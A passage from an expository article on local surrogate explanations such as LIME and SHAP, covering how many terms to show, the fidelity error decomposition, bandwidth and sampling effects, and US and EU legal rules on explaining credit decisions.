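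Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that people could tell which explanations helped them. An increase in rating from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −3 and +5 points. In Lage and colleagues' study, however, ratings closely followed response times. They note that workers on Mechanical Turk may prefer easy explanations because working faster effectively earns them more per hour. Ratings may therefore reflect the effort an explanation takes but be a poor measure of understanding.

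There is also some evidence that more terms can help. *CoAX* (2026) reports virtual experiments, in which a computational model of a human reader replaces the participants. As the number of displayed attributes rose, the simulated readers understood a wine-quality model less well without explanations, but better with attributions, which give a contribution for each attribute. Simulated readers don't get tired or bored, so this is weak evidence about people, but it suggests that the harm from a long list depends on what each line contains.

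### When the number of terms misleads

Suppose one explanation of a health prediction lists gamma-GTP, serum creatinine and haemoglobin, and another lists age, height, weight, sex, smoking and exercise. Most people without medical training would probably disagree with a measure that rates the first as twice as readable because it has half as many terms.

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, tested the effect of using more familiar features while keeping the number of features at five. They asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two data sets, one about customers leaving a telephone company and one about detecting smokers from medical measurements. For each data set, they trained one random forest on the five most informative features and another on the five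 best-understood features from a slightly longer list of informative ones. In the medical data, choosing the better-understood features replaced gamma-GTP and serum creatinine with age and weight. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class, differed by less than 0.2 percentage points between the two forests in both data sets.

Sixty people then compared pairs of explanations of the two forests' predictions and picked the one they understood better. They chose the familiar features in 185 of 300 comparisons for the telephone data and in 200 of 300 for the medical data. Another 59 people rated the explanations separately on a scale from 10 to 50. The familiar features scored only 1.0 and 0.1 points higher, which could be chance. Rossberg and colleagues suggest that the rating scale, which nobody has formally validated, may be too noisy. They also acknowledge that they measured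 perceived rather than actual understanding.

Since every explanation had five terms, we can't tell from the study how many familiar terms are equivalent to one obscure one. It does show that people notice a difference that counting terms doesn't capture. A developer may also guess wrong about which features readers understand. "Hearing (right)" seems obvious but received a fairly low rating, perhaps because of its units.

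The number of terms also doesn't measure what readers conclude from missing features. For example, a hypothetical model could add up ten contributions: 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.05 from four features, and 0.04 from each of six others. With K = 4, the explanation lists the first four. The other six contribute 0.24 in total, more than any two of the listed features combined, but a reader who assumes missing features are irrelevant would expect changing all six to have no effect.

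Koriche and colleagues give a loan example in which the same inference would be wrong. A strict guarantee of approval requires six conditions, including citizenship and length of employment. A shorter explanation includes only the conditions on income and the ratio of debt to income, but in their example 2% of applicants who meet both are still refused. A reader can tell from the 2% figure that exceptions exist, but not that citizenship could be the cause.

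An explanation could show the combined contribution of all omitted features in only one more line. This is easy with SHAP values, which sum to a known total. LIME has no such remainder, because its surrogate gives the omitted features a weight of exactly zero. The closest substitute is the surrogate's R², which few lay readers could interpret.

Earlier studies that Lage and colleagues cite also suggest that short explanations have drawbacks for readers. Kulesza and colleagues (2013) found that participants needed complete explanations to form an accurate idea of how a recommendation system worked. In clinical decision support, Bussone and colleagues (2015) found that very detailed explanations increased trust but made people rely on the system too much, while short or absent ones prevented over-reliance but lowered trust.

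### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law has required lenders to give reasons since long before LIME. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to get them. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the required notices, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that "more than four reasons is not likely to be helpful".

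The same commentary requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a credit scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. This rule takes precedence over the advice about four reasons. If six factors were principal reasons, the lender has to disclose all six, and software with a fixed K of 4 would produce an unlawful notice.

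In other respects the law requires less than LIME provides. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as the reason without saying that it was too short or giving its weight. The lender must name the real factor even when the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness, as with the age of a car, so a true reason is acceptable even if it is implausible in Sun's terms.

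A reason can also be true and short but still unacceptable. Under Regulation B, a creditor's notice to an applicant may not say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. That explanation serves neither of the purposes Congress had for these notices, which were to discourage discrimination and to let people improve their credit standing or correct mistaken information.

The commentary allows various methods for choosing the reasons. For example, a lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and report the largest shortfalls. This works well for a scorecard, where each factor has its own points. A black box with interactions has no such points, so a lender would have to get them from a method such as SHAP or a surrogate, and the ranking could then depend on the method.

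The CFPB wrote in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), published in the Federal Register (2022), that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so means they cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. It added in a footnote that because post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, lenders must still be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". It did not specify a test or a minimum level of fidelity.

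The bureau withdrew that circular on May 12, 2025, along with 66 other documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final, since the bureau was still reviewing its guidance. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the bureau did not question the content or conclusions of any of the documents in the notice.

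The withdrawal removed the only one of these texts that mentions post-hoc explanations, but the duty to be accurate remains, because the circular was a statement of policy and imposed no requirements of its own. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from July 21. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists three changes, which concern discrimination by effect, the discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose credit programmes. None of them concerns the reasons for a refusal, and in August 2026 the commentary still contained both the advice about four reasons and the accuracy requirement. A lender that uses a surrogate is therefore still responsible for the accuracy of its reasons, but has no official guidance on how to check them.

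### Concise and accurate explanations in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had judged, through an automated assessment, that the customer was not creditworthy enough.

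The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data in reaching the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A formula is the most faithful explanation possible, so fidelity alone does not satisfy the judgment. A readable account of some other procedure would also fail, because the explanation must cover what was "actually applied".

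The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their personal data would have led to a different result. A company can find this out by changing the data and running the model again, without fitting a surrogate. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

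The judgment doesn't specify how many terms an explanation should have, and even experts disagree about which formats are intelligible. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under the GDPR, participants looked at SHAP plots for single decisions. One called the plot "too difficult for me", and two thought such explanations could mislead. Others found them partly useful because a customer would at least know where to ask further questions. One participant said that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation".

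Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right. It applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. When a decision based on such a system's output has legal or similarly significant effects, the affected person can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Like the US rule on principal reasons, this allows an organisation to leave out minor factors but not important ones.

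Article 86 of the Act was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. For systems listed in Annex III, the new date is December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the postponement may not apply to the right it grants.

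## Why a shorter explanation fits the model less well

A surrogate with two terms usually matches the black box less closely than one with ten because it leaves out more terms. Unsuitable components and strong non-linearity, which Ribeiro and colleagues also named as limits, reduce fidelity too, as does fitting the surrogate to a limited number of perturbations. Raising K directly reduces only the loss from missing terms, and it can make the loss from limited sampling worse.

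### Splitting the error into four parts

Fix a distribution of perturbations and compare the black box f with four stand-ins, each more restricted than the last:

- m returns, for each combination of present and absent components, the average of f over all perturbations with that combination.
- l is the weighted sum of all the components, plus a constant, that comes closest to f.
- g_K is the closest such sum with at most K components.
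- ĝ is the surrogate that the software returns after seeing a finite sample.

With D as the mean squared difference, the error of the returned surrogate is exactly

D(ĝ, f) = D(m, f) + D(l, m) + D(g_K, l) + [D(ĝ, l) − D(g_K, l)]

The cross terms are zero because a least-squares fit leaves a remainder uncorrelated with everything the fit could have used. None of the four parts can be negative.

D(m, f) is the coarseness error, which arises when f gives different outputs for perturbations that have the same components. D(l, m) is the interaction error, the part of the behaviour that depends on combinations of components, which no weighted sum can reproduce. D(g_K, l) is the budget error, which comes from stopping at K terms. The bracket is the fitting error, which comes from noise in the sample and from selection rules that miss the best set of K components.

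### A model with four features

Let the features a, b, c and d each be −1 or +1, independently and with equal probability, and let the model be

f = 4a + 3b + 2c + d + 3ab + bc

Here the features are the components, so the coarseness error is zero. The fitting error is also zero with unlimited perturbations and the best choice of terms.

Each of the six terms averages to zero, and so does the product of any two of them. For example, ab times bc is ac, because b² is always 1. The variance of f is therefore the sum of the squared weights, 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 + 9 + 1 = 40. For the same reason, the best surrogate has the same weights as the model for the terms it keeps, and its error is the sum of the squared weights of the terms it drops. The best K single features are the K with the largest weights.

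| Terms kept | Budget error | Interaction error | R² | Output at (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 14 | 10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| a, b | 5 | 10 | 0.625 | 7 |
| a, b, c | 1 | 10 | 0.725 | 9 |
| a, b, c, d | 0 | 10 | 0.75 | 10 |

The gains shrink quickly because they depend on squared weights. Feature d has a quarter of a's weight but adds only a sixteenth as much to R². At K = 2, two thirds of the error comes from interactions, and adding more single features cannot reduce that part. If the surrogate may include products, the three terms a, b and ab reach an R² of 0.85, which is higher than all four single features reach together.

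At the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the model returns 14 but the two-term surrogate returns 7, because all four omitted terms are positive there. At (1, 1, −1, −1), the omitted terms nearly cancel, so the model returns 6, while the surrogate still returns 7 because it depends only on a and b. An R² of 0.625 is therefore a poor guide to the error at any particular input.

Anchoring would close the gap at (1, 1, 1, 1) but worsen the overall fit. The best two-term surrogate that returns 14 there adds a third of the missing 7 to the constant and to each of the two weights. This raises the squared error from 15 to 31.3 and lowers R² from 0.625 to 0.22.

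All these figures are for the case where every combination of features is equally likely. Close to a single input, an interaction such as ab acts partly like separate effects of a and b, so a weighted sum can fit the model better.

### More terms and limited samples

The error of the best surrogate cannot rise as K, the maximum number of terms, grows. Any surrogate with three terms is also allowed when K is four, since the fourth term can have a weight of zero, so raising K only adds options.

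Adding terms doesn't always reduce the error, though. The error stays the same if the remaining features don't affect the output, or affect it only in combination. For the model f = ab, the best weight for each single feature is zero, and R² is 0 at every K even though a and b determine the output completely.

A fitted surrogate has no such guarantee. In the four-feature example, with n equally weighted perturbations, the constant and each fitted coefficient have a sampling variance of about D(g_K, f)/n. These variances together add about (K + 1) × D(g_K, f)/n to the error. For K = 4 this is 50/n, which is 1 with 50 perturbations and 0.01 with 5,000.

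Suppose the model also had a fifth feature with a weight of 0.1. Including it would remove 0.01 of the budget error and add about 10/n of fitting error, so it would improve the surrogate only with more than about 1,000 perturbations. With fewer, the longer explanation would be less accurate on average, but this would be visible only on fresh perturbations, because its error on the ones used to fit it would still go down.

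Koriche and colleagues tested how many perturbations a five-term explanation needs by raising the number from 100 to 100,000 on four data sets. The error of their anchored surrogates fell sharply at first, then levelled off at about 1,000 perturbations on two of the data sets and 5,000 on the others. The remaining error arises because a weighted sum of five terms can't fully reproduce the model's behaviour.

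Their mathematical guarantee requires far more perturbations. For K = 5 and 100 features, it takes about 2.9 million to keep the error on new perturbations within 0.1 of the measured error, with 95% confidence. The required number grows with (K + 1)⁴, so increasing K from 5 to 10 would multiply it by about 11. The guarantee has to cover the worst possible model, and the experiments suggest that ordinary models need far fewer perturbations.

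### How much error five terms leave on real data

For K = 5, Koriche and colleagues compared their best anchored surrogate with an anchored weighted sum that could use any number of features, with a limit on the total size of its weights. The errors below are a quarter of the mean squared difference, for outputs between −1 and +1. The black boxes are neural networks that return only labels on the first three data sets and numbers on the others.

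| Data set | Yes-or-no features | Error with 5 terms | Error with many terms | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 17 | 0.107 | 0.090 | 16% |
| Adult | 42 | 0.152 | 0.114 | 25% |
| Nomao | 149 | 0.224 | 0.124 | 45% |
| California Housing | 32 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 40% |
| Communities and Crime | 367 | 0.023 | 0.011 | 52% |
| Cancer Drug Response | 1,652 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 83% |

On Credit Approval, lifting the cap on the number of terms removes only about a sixth of the error. Most of the rest is probably interaction error, since a weighted sum can't reproduce a function that jumps between two labels. On Cancer Drug Response, the cap seems to account for most of the error. This comparison probably understates the long explanation's error, because Koriche and colleagues measured it on the same 5,000 perturbations they used to fit the explanation, and the surrogates for that data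 set had about 1,400 non-zero weights.

A poor search for the five terms is unlikely to explain much of the loss. A solver proved its solutions optimal on every data set with 69 or fewer features. A much faster approximate method had an error within 6% of the solver's on all 16 data sets, and the two errors matched to three decimal places on 12 of them.

LIME's advantage over these anchored surrogates tended to be larger the further it missed the black box's output at the explained input (r = 0.92). In 56 of 160 tasks, LIME did worse than the best anchored surrogate, even though it didn't have to meet the anchoring condition.

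Koriche and colleagues plotted the relevance error for K from 1 to 8 on Adult, COMPAS (a data set on reoffending), California Housing and Student Performance. The relevance error is how much the black box's output changes among inputs that the surrogate scores the same as the one being explained. For the anchored surrogates, it fell with every additional term on all four data sets.

This result wasn't guaranteed, because every extra term narrows the set of perturbations that share all the listed features with the explained input, and the model could behave worse than average on that smaller set. In this setting, the relevance error can be up to 1.37ᴷ times the fidelity error (4.8 times at K = 5 and about 12 times at K = 8), but the measured ratio at K = 5 never exceeded 1.95. LIME's relevance error was higher than that of the anchored surrogates at every K, and on COMPAS it didn't fall steadily.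 At K = 8 it was roughly four times that of the best anchored surrogate, so a longer list doesn't necessarily make an unanchored explanation more relevant.

### Components too coarse for the behaviour

No value of K can make the surrogate fit the model that labels sepia photographs "retro". A full-colour copy has all the same patches as the sepia original, so the surrogate must give both the same output.

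This failure may not lower the fidelity score. LIME perturbs an image only by turning patches grey, so none of the perturbed copies shows the scene in full colour. If the model responds to the share of the image that is sepia, a surrogate that weights each patch in proportion to its size could match it perfectly on those copies. The reader would see a map of patches and no mention of colour. The error would appear only if someone also tested the surrogate on recoloured copies.

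In tables, coarse components lower the surrogate's R² because LIME draws different values from within the same bin. Consider a black box that returns its one input x, where x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and LIME uses four equal bins. If the explained value is 0.9, the only component is "x is above 0.75". The best surrogate returns 0.875 when that is true and 0.375 when it is false, for an R² of 0.56. If the explained value is 0.3, R² is only 0.06. The weight is also negative (−0.17), even though the output always rises with x, because values in that bin are lower on average than values outside it. The black box is linear and has a single feature, so neither interactions nor the budget can cause these results.

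Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved that this kind of error generally persists even at the explained input. They studied a version of LIME with bins, Gaussian perturbations and no limit on the number of terms, applied to a linear black box. As the number of perturbations grows, the surrogate's output at the explained input approaches the black box's output at a different point, the weighted average position of the perturbations that fall in the same bin as the explained input for every feature. The error therefore approaches a non-zero value unless the explained input lies at that average or the differences for several features cancel. They repeated the procedure 100 times for a model equal to 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features it didn't use, and the errors clustered around the non-zero value they had predicted.

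All of the error comes from the bins, because the surrogate in the proof keeps every term and the model has no interactions. Garreau and von Luxburg expect LIME to behave worse on more complicated models, but the proof doesn't cover those models.

In a later analysis that covers almost any model, Garreau and von Luxburg point out that the default software's sampling depends only on which bins the explained input falls into. All inputs in the same bins therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. If the model's output varies among those inputs, one surrogate can't match it at all of them. Two very similar inputs on opposite sides of a bin boundary can also get quite different explanations.

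The number of bins can even remove an important feature from the explanation. In one experiment, the black box was a linear model with ten features, each spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the explained input was near the middle. With four bins per feature, the explanation's weights were clearly different from zero. With five, all ten were close to zero, because each feature's average value was about the same inside the middle bin as outside it. Thinner bins would describe the input's position more precisely, but the best number of bins isn't obvious, and a feature in the middle bin can disappear whatever weight the model gives it.

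### Why two runs can list different features

LIME draws new perturbations each time it runs, so its weights vary from run to run. Garreau and von Luxburg usually ran it 100 times on each input to show the spread. They proved that the weights settle around fixed values as the number of perturbations grows, and they recommend using as many as possible. But those values are the weights of the best-fitting weighted sum, and even that sum can fit the model badly, however stable its weights are.

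Limiting the number of features in an explanation makes small variations more visible. If two features have weights of 0.101 and 0.099 and the list has room for only one of them, a tiny change in the sample can replace one with the other. The reader then gets a different reason, though the change would be hardly noticeable if both weights were shown.

Correlated features make such near-ties more common. Suppose a model includes 3 × income + 2 × savings, with each feature coded as −1 or +1, and that only one of the two can go on the list. If the features have a correlation of ρ, the variation that income alone accounts for exceeds the variation that savings alone accounts for by

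(3 + 2ρ)² − (2 + 3ρ)² = 5 × (1 − ρ²)

When the features are independent, income alone reproduces 5 more units of variance than savings alone. At a correlation of 0.9, the difference shrinks to 0.95, because each feature then predicts most of the variation in the other. Income alone would reproduce 97% of the variance in this part of the model, and savings alone would reproduce 93%.

Suppose the rest of the model adds independent variation with a variance of 30, and a run uses 500 perturbations. By a normal approximation, the run would pick savings over income about 18% of the time if their correlation were 0.9, and about 0.2% of the time if they were independent. If the model gave the two features equal weights, each would be equally likely to be picked. The listed feature's weight would also include part of the omitted feature's effect. With a correlation of 0.9, the best weight for income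 alone is 3 + 2 × 0.9 = 4.8, although the model's own weight for income is 3.

LIME's default sampler for tables avoids this problem because it samples each column independently. Garreau and von Luxburg note that even features that are highly correlated in the training data are uncorrelated in the perturbations. A sampler that uses real records avoids unrealistic combinations of values, but it restores the correlation and the unstable choice between similar features.

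### How many queries a short list requires

Even if a model depends on only a few features, the software needs enough queries to find them. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, calculate a minimum number of queries by treating the explanation as a message and each query to the black box as one use of a noisy communication channel.

Identifying the right 6 words out of 100 takes about 30 bits of information, because there are roughly 2³⁰ possible sets. If each query supplied at most one bit, no method could reliably find the set with fewer than 30 queries. In general, for k important features among d, the number of queries T has to satisfy approximately

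T > (k / C) × log₂(d / k)

where C is the largest number of bits that one query can supply. Below the limit, the chance of finding exactly the right features falls towards zero as the problem grows, whatever algorithm one uses. Above it, an exhaustive search over all sets of k features succeeds almost always.

The number of queries needed to find a short list of important features grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, d. Choosing 6 words from 1,000 takes about 50 bits and choosing 6 from 10,000 takes about 70, so ten times as many words require only about 40% more queries. But the number needed to estimate a weight for every feature grows at least in proportion to d. A short list therefore takes fewer queries to find than a full set of weights, provided the model is sparse.

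Practical methods need more queries than the calculated minimum. Karakaya and Ercetin simulated a linear model with 12 features, of which 2 mattered. Exhaustive search began to succeed close to that minimum. The Lasso, which stands in for LIME in this experiment, needed more queries, and ordinary least squares on all 12 features needed the most.

Interactions between features caused a different kind of failure in a simulation with fewer queries than features and no random noise. As the interactions became comparable in size to the linear part of the model, both the Lasso and a regression on all features kept selecting the wrong sets of features, and strengthening the linear signal didn't bring the failure rate to zero. Interaction error is separate from fitting error in the error decomposition, but when queries are scarce, interaction error also makes the right terms harder to find.

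For images, a limit on queries also limits how finely the image can usefully be divided. Karakaya and Ercetin used a photograph of an astronaut and a simple black box that summed the brightness of the face region and added noise. With 300 queries, the recovered map matched the true region well when the image had far fewer than 150 patches, but the match collapsed as the number of patches approached 300. Smaller patches can follow an object's outline more exactly, but with a fixed number of queries, using more of them increases the error in fitting their weights. Part of the collapse may be due to the method, a ridge regression with one weight per patch, which would estimate 300 weights poorly from 300 noisy observations in any case.

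The calculated limit may also be too pessimistic for real black boxes. Karakaya and Ercetin treat whatever a weighted sum can't express as random Gaussian noise, and say this gives a lower bound on the information in a query. A deterministic model's interactions aren't random, so a method that used their structure might need fewer queries. The limit is unlikely to matter much with 5,000 perturbations and a text of 100 words. It matters more for images with many patches and for models that are slow or expensive to query.

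### Whether a simple approximation of the whole model exists

More terms usually improve the fit. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) examines how complex an approximation has to be to reach any desired accuracy, and answers this for approximations of a whole yes-or-no classifier, not for explanations of single predictions. The approximations are decision trees whose questions come from a fixed family. The paper measures their complexity by depth, the largest number of questions needed for any input.

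They prove that exactly one of three things is true for any classifier and any sufficiently simple family of questions:

- For some distribution of inputs, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the classifier.
- Trees can get arbitrarily close under every distribution, but no formula based on the desired accuracy alone limits the depth they need.
- One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

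A disk in the plane illustrates all three, with points inside labelled "yes" and points outside labelled "no". If the tree's questions can involve only the horizontal coordinate, it can't separate two points that lie one above the other, so it can't approximate the disk. As in the sepia problem, the questions don't cover what the classifier responds to. If the questions can use any straight line, the tree can approximate the disk as closely as desired, but it needs more and more lines as the inputs concentrate near the edge. If no inputs lie in a narrow ring around the disk, a polygon that fits inside the ring separates the two classes perfectly, and the number of sides it needs doesn't depend on how the inputs are distributed elsewhere.

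Surprisingly, there is no case in between, such as a depth that has to grow slowly as the allowed error shrinks. The proof starts from the weak requirement that trees of some fixed depth beat a coin toss by a fixed margin under every distribution. If they do, a majority vote among a fixed number of such trees can reach any accuracy, and that vote is equivalent to a single tree of fixed depth. If they don't, mixing the difficult distributions gives a single distribution under which no fixed depth is enough. For more flexible families of questions, Bressan and colleagues prove only that the depth grows at most with the logarithm of 1/error, and leave open whether a fixed depth would be enough.

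The theorem gives little help in choosing K. A classifier that depends only on 100 yes-or-no features always has an exact tree of depth 100, which tests every feature, so it belongs to the fixed-depth case, but this doesn't help someone who wants a list of only six features. A model that is hard to approximate as a whole can also be easy to approximate near a single prediction. For example, a disk looks almost like a half-plane near one point on its edge, so a straight line follows the edge closely there.

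## What narrowing the neighbourhood gains and loses

LIME assumes that a complex model behaves simply near any one input. This holds for smooth models, since any smooth curve looks like a straight line under enough magnification. Interactions between features also matter less, because they make a weighted sum inaccurate only when two features change together, which rarely happens in a small neighbourhood. But the linear approximation can still depend on a hundred features, and narrowing the neighbourhood doesn't reduce that number.

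### The four-feature example near one input

The model f = 4a + 3b + 2c + d + 3ab + bc returns 14 at (1, 1, 1, 1). Suppose that each feature flips to −1 with probability 0.1, rather than every combination of features being equally likely. Since b is now usually 1, the term 3ab mostly behaves like 3a, and a's effect grows. Each feature averages m = 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, and the best weights are 4 + 3m = 6.4 for a, 3 + 4m = 6.2 for b, 2 + m = 2.8 for c, and 1 for d.

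Each feature has a variance of v = 1 − m² = 0.36. A feature with weight w contributes w²v to the variance of the output, while the remainder of an interaction with weight w contributes w²v². As flips become rarer, v approaches zero and v² shrinks much faster.

| | All combinations equally likely | 10% flips | 1% flips | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² with 1 term | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| R² with 2 terms | 0.625 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
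| R² with 3 terms | 0.725 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| R² with 4 terms | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.996 | 1 |
| Variance of the output | 40 | 33 | 4.2 | 0 |

As the neighbourhood narrows, the interaction error falls from 25% of the variance to 4%, then to 0.4%, but the budget error changes little. With two terms, the omitted features c and d account for 12.5% of the variance in the wide neighbourhood and still account for 9.3% in the limit, because their contributions shrink at the same rate as those of a and b.

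A one-term explanation gains almost nothing from a narrower neighbourhood. Close to the input, a and b matter equally, since flipping either one takes the output from 14 to 0. The explanation can include only one of them, and sampling noise may determine which.

Narrowing looks much more successful when measured by raw error than by R². The one-term surrogate's root-mean-square error falls from 4.9 to 1.5 between the first and third columns, mostly because there is less variation left to explain. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) reports raw errors of this kind. On wine data with 13 features, LIME's error in approximating a naive Bayes classifier's probabilities fell from 0.652 at the default bandwidth to 0.009 at a bandwidth of 0.1. Without an R², we can't tell how much of that improvement comes from a better fit and how much from the classifier's output barely changing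 over so small a region. An error of 0.652 is bad in any case, since a surrogate that always returned 0.5 could never be wrong by more than 0.5.

Narrowing the neighbourhood clearly makes the surrogate more accurate at the explained input, where the model returns 14. Without anchoring, the best two-term surrogate returns 7 there when all combinations are equally likely, 13.1 with 10% flips and 13.9 with 1% flips.

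### Why LIME's weights collapse

LIME draws its perturbations widely and uses the bandwidth only to give distant ones less weight. A small bandwidth leaves nearly all of them with little weight.

Gaudel and colleagues varied the bandwidth for a random forest trained on wine data, using four-term explanations and no binning. At a bandwidth of 0.1, every weight in the explanation was zero because almost all the proximity weight was on the explained input, and a regression can't separate the effects of several features using a single point. Raising the bandwidth from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. For the two wines whose results they plot, R² did not rise above about 0.6 at any bandwidth.

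*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) gives the example of an image with 20 patches and a bandwidth of 0.25. A copy of the image that has lost one patch gets a weight of e⁻¹⁶, or about 10⁻⁷, and a copy that has lost half of them gets about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about 2 in 100,000 random copies lose fewer than two patches. The weighted errors are therefore so small that the ridge penalty dominates the fit and pushes every patch's coefficient towards zero. On 100 ImageNet photographs, with 2,048 random copies of each, LIME's R² was close to zero at bandwidths of 0.25 and 0.5.

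These figures depend on how one measures distance. Tan and colleagues count the missing patches, but *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) gives a different default formula for LIME's popular implementation. Under that formula, a copy missing one patch of 20 keeps nearly its full weight, so a default run on an image need not collapse.

The same paper argues that if the regression has no penalty and includes every combination of components, its weights approach the leave-one-out differences as the bandwidth shrinks. It supports this with numerical checks but no proof. A leave-one-out difference is the drop in output when one component alone is removed. In the four-feature example, these drops are 14, 14, 6 and 2.

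Garreau and von Luxburg write that the weights vanish as the bandwidth goes to zero, and their plots show this. However, their formula assumes no penalty, and expanding it for small bandwidths gives leave-one-out differences rather than zeros. The zeros in their plots probably come from the ridge penalty, which they kept in the experiments. So the collapse is a fault of LIME's sampling and penalty, and small neighbourhoods can still have good explanations.

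Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a large bandwidth to avoid the problem, and they consider the default for tabular data satisfactory. But with that default, their formula gives a perturbation that shares no bin with the explained input about half the weight of one that shares every bin. Shrestha and colleagues say this default "cannot be regarded as truly local".

### Sampling close to the input

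One remedy, used by Gaudel and colleagues in S-LIME, is to draw the perturbations near the input and weight them all equally. For tables, S-LIME adds Gaussian noise to the features, with the bandwidth as its standard deviation. For images, it fades each patch part of the way towards black instead of removing it. If the model is smooth and the number of terms is unlimited, the explanation's weights approach the model's gradient as the bandwidth shrinks, so they don't collapse.

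Gaudel and colleagues tested whether S-LIME identifies the right features by using black boxes simple enough to read. For each method, they chose the bandwidth with the highest average R². For a logistic regression on the COMPAS data set on reoffending, S-LIME found all the features the model used, while LIME found 52% of them. For a decision tree on the same data, S-LIME found 66% and LIME found 65%.

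S-LIME doesn't help with models like the decision tree. Trees and random forests return constant values over whole regions, with jumps in between, so the output is flat close to almost any input. S-LIME then correctly returns zero for every feature, which is useless as an explanation. Gaudel and colleagues suggest a larger bandwidth or an explanation made of rules in such cases. S-LIME also can't be used for text, because a word is either present or absent, with no values in between.

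Tan and colleagues offer a version that still switches components fully on or off, but samples them with the probabilities that LIME's weights imply. At a bandwidth of 0.5, each patch disappears with probability 0.018, so about 30% of copies of a 20-patch image lose at least one patch, which gives the regression some variation to fit. At 0.25, the same formula removes a given patch about once in nine million draws. Practically every copy would then be the original image, and an explanation could be stable only because it contains no information. When components can only be on or off, the smallest possible change is to remove one of them, however small the bandwidth.

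The best bandwidth also varies between inputs. For three inputs to a deep neural network that classifies the light curves of stars, S-LIME's R² peaked at bandwidths of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. For a logistic regression on the same data, the same bandwidths worked best for every input. A simple explanation may well fit a complex model in a small enough neighbourhood, but the bandwidth required can differ 200-fold between inputs.

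### Bandwidths that erase or reverse a feature

Even without a collapse, changing the bandwidth can remove an important feature from an explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg explained the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, which depends equally strongly on two features. At a bandwidth of 1, the weights were about 11.4 and −4.1. At a bandwidth of 0.53, the second feature's weight was zero, while the first feature's was still clearly non-zero.

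The cause is the combination of bins and proximity weights. Suppose a feature is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and the explained value x lies in a bin with midpoint M. With a tiny bandwidth, the weighted perturbations centre on x. As the bandwidth grows, their centre slides towards μ. If it passes through M on the way, the feature has the same weighted average inside the bin as outside it, and a linear model's weight for that feature is zero. This happens when

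bandwidth² = σ² × (x − M) / (M − μ)

provided the right-hand side is positive, which means that M lies between x and μ. For example, take a feature with mean 0 and variance 1, and an explained value of 0.43 in the bin from 0 to 0.67. The feature disappears at a bandwidth of about 0.53. Below that its weight returns with the wrong sign. Few users will hit the exact value by accident, but anywhere near it the weight is small, and a sparsity budget is likely to cut the feature.

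A weight can also change sign because a feature's average effect differs between neighbourhoods. Consider f = 3a − 4ab, explained at a = b = 1. If all combinations are equally likely, the best weight for a is +1, because a raises the output on average. If flips are rare, b is nearly always 1, so a lowers the output and its weight approaches −1. At a flip probability of 0.25, the weight is zero. All three weights are correct for their neighbourhoods, but a reader would draw different conclusions about a depending on which one they saw. Garreau and von Luxburg also found a sign change in explanations of a model trained on real wine data.

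*Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that a slight change of bandwidth greatly changed LIME's weights for a random forest trained on 80% of a set of 1,000 German credit records and explained on the rest. It also notes that in practice nobody knows the true local importance of the features, so there is nothing to tune the bandwidth against. People still set it by hand. For example, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses 0.1 "to preserve locality", the value at which Gaudel and colleagues got only zeros. The two set-ups generate perturbations differently, so the same bandwidth need not have given the same result, but for the same reason a reader can infer very little from the value 0.1 alone.

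### The no-free-lunch theorem

A surrogate that fits one neighbourhood very well can be useless in another. In the four-feature example, the best two-term surrogate is 4a + 3b when all combinations are equally likely, but 0.48 + 6.4a + 6.2b with 10% flips.

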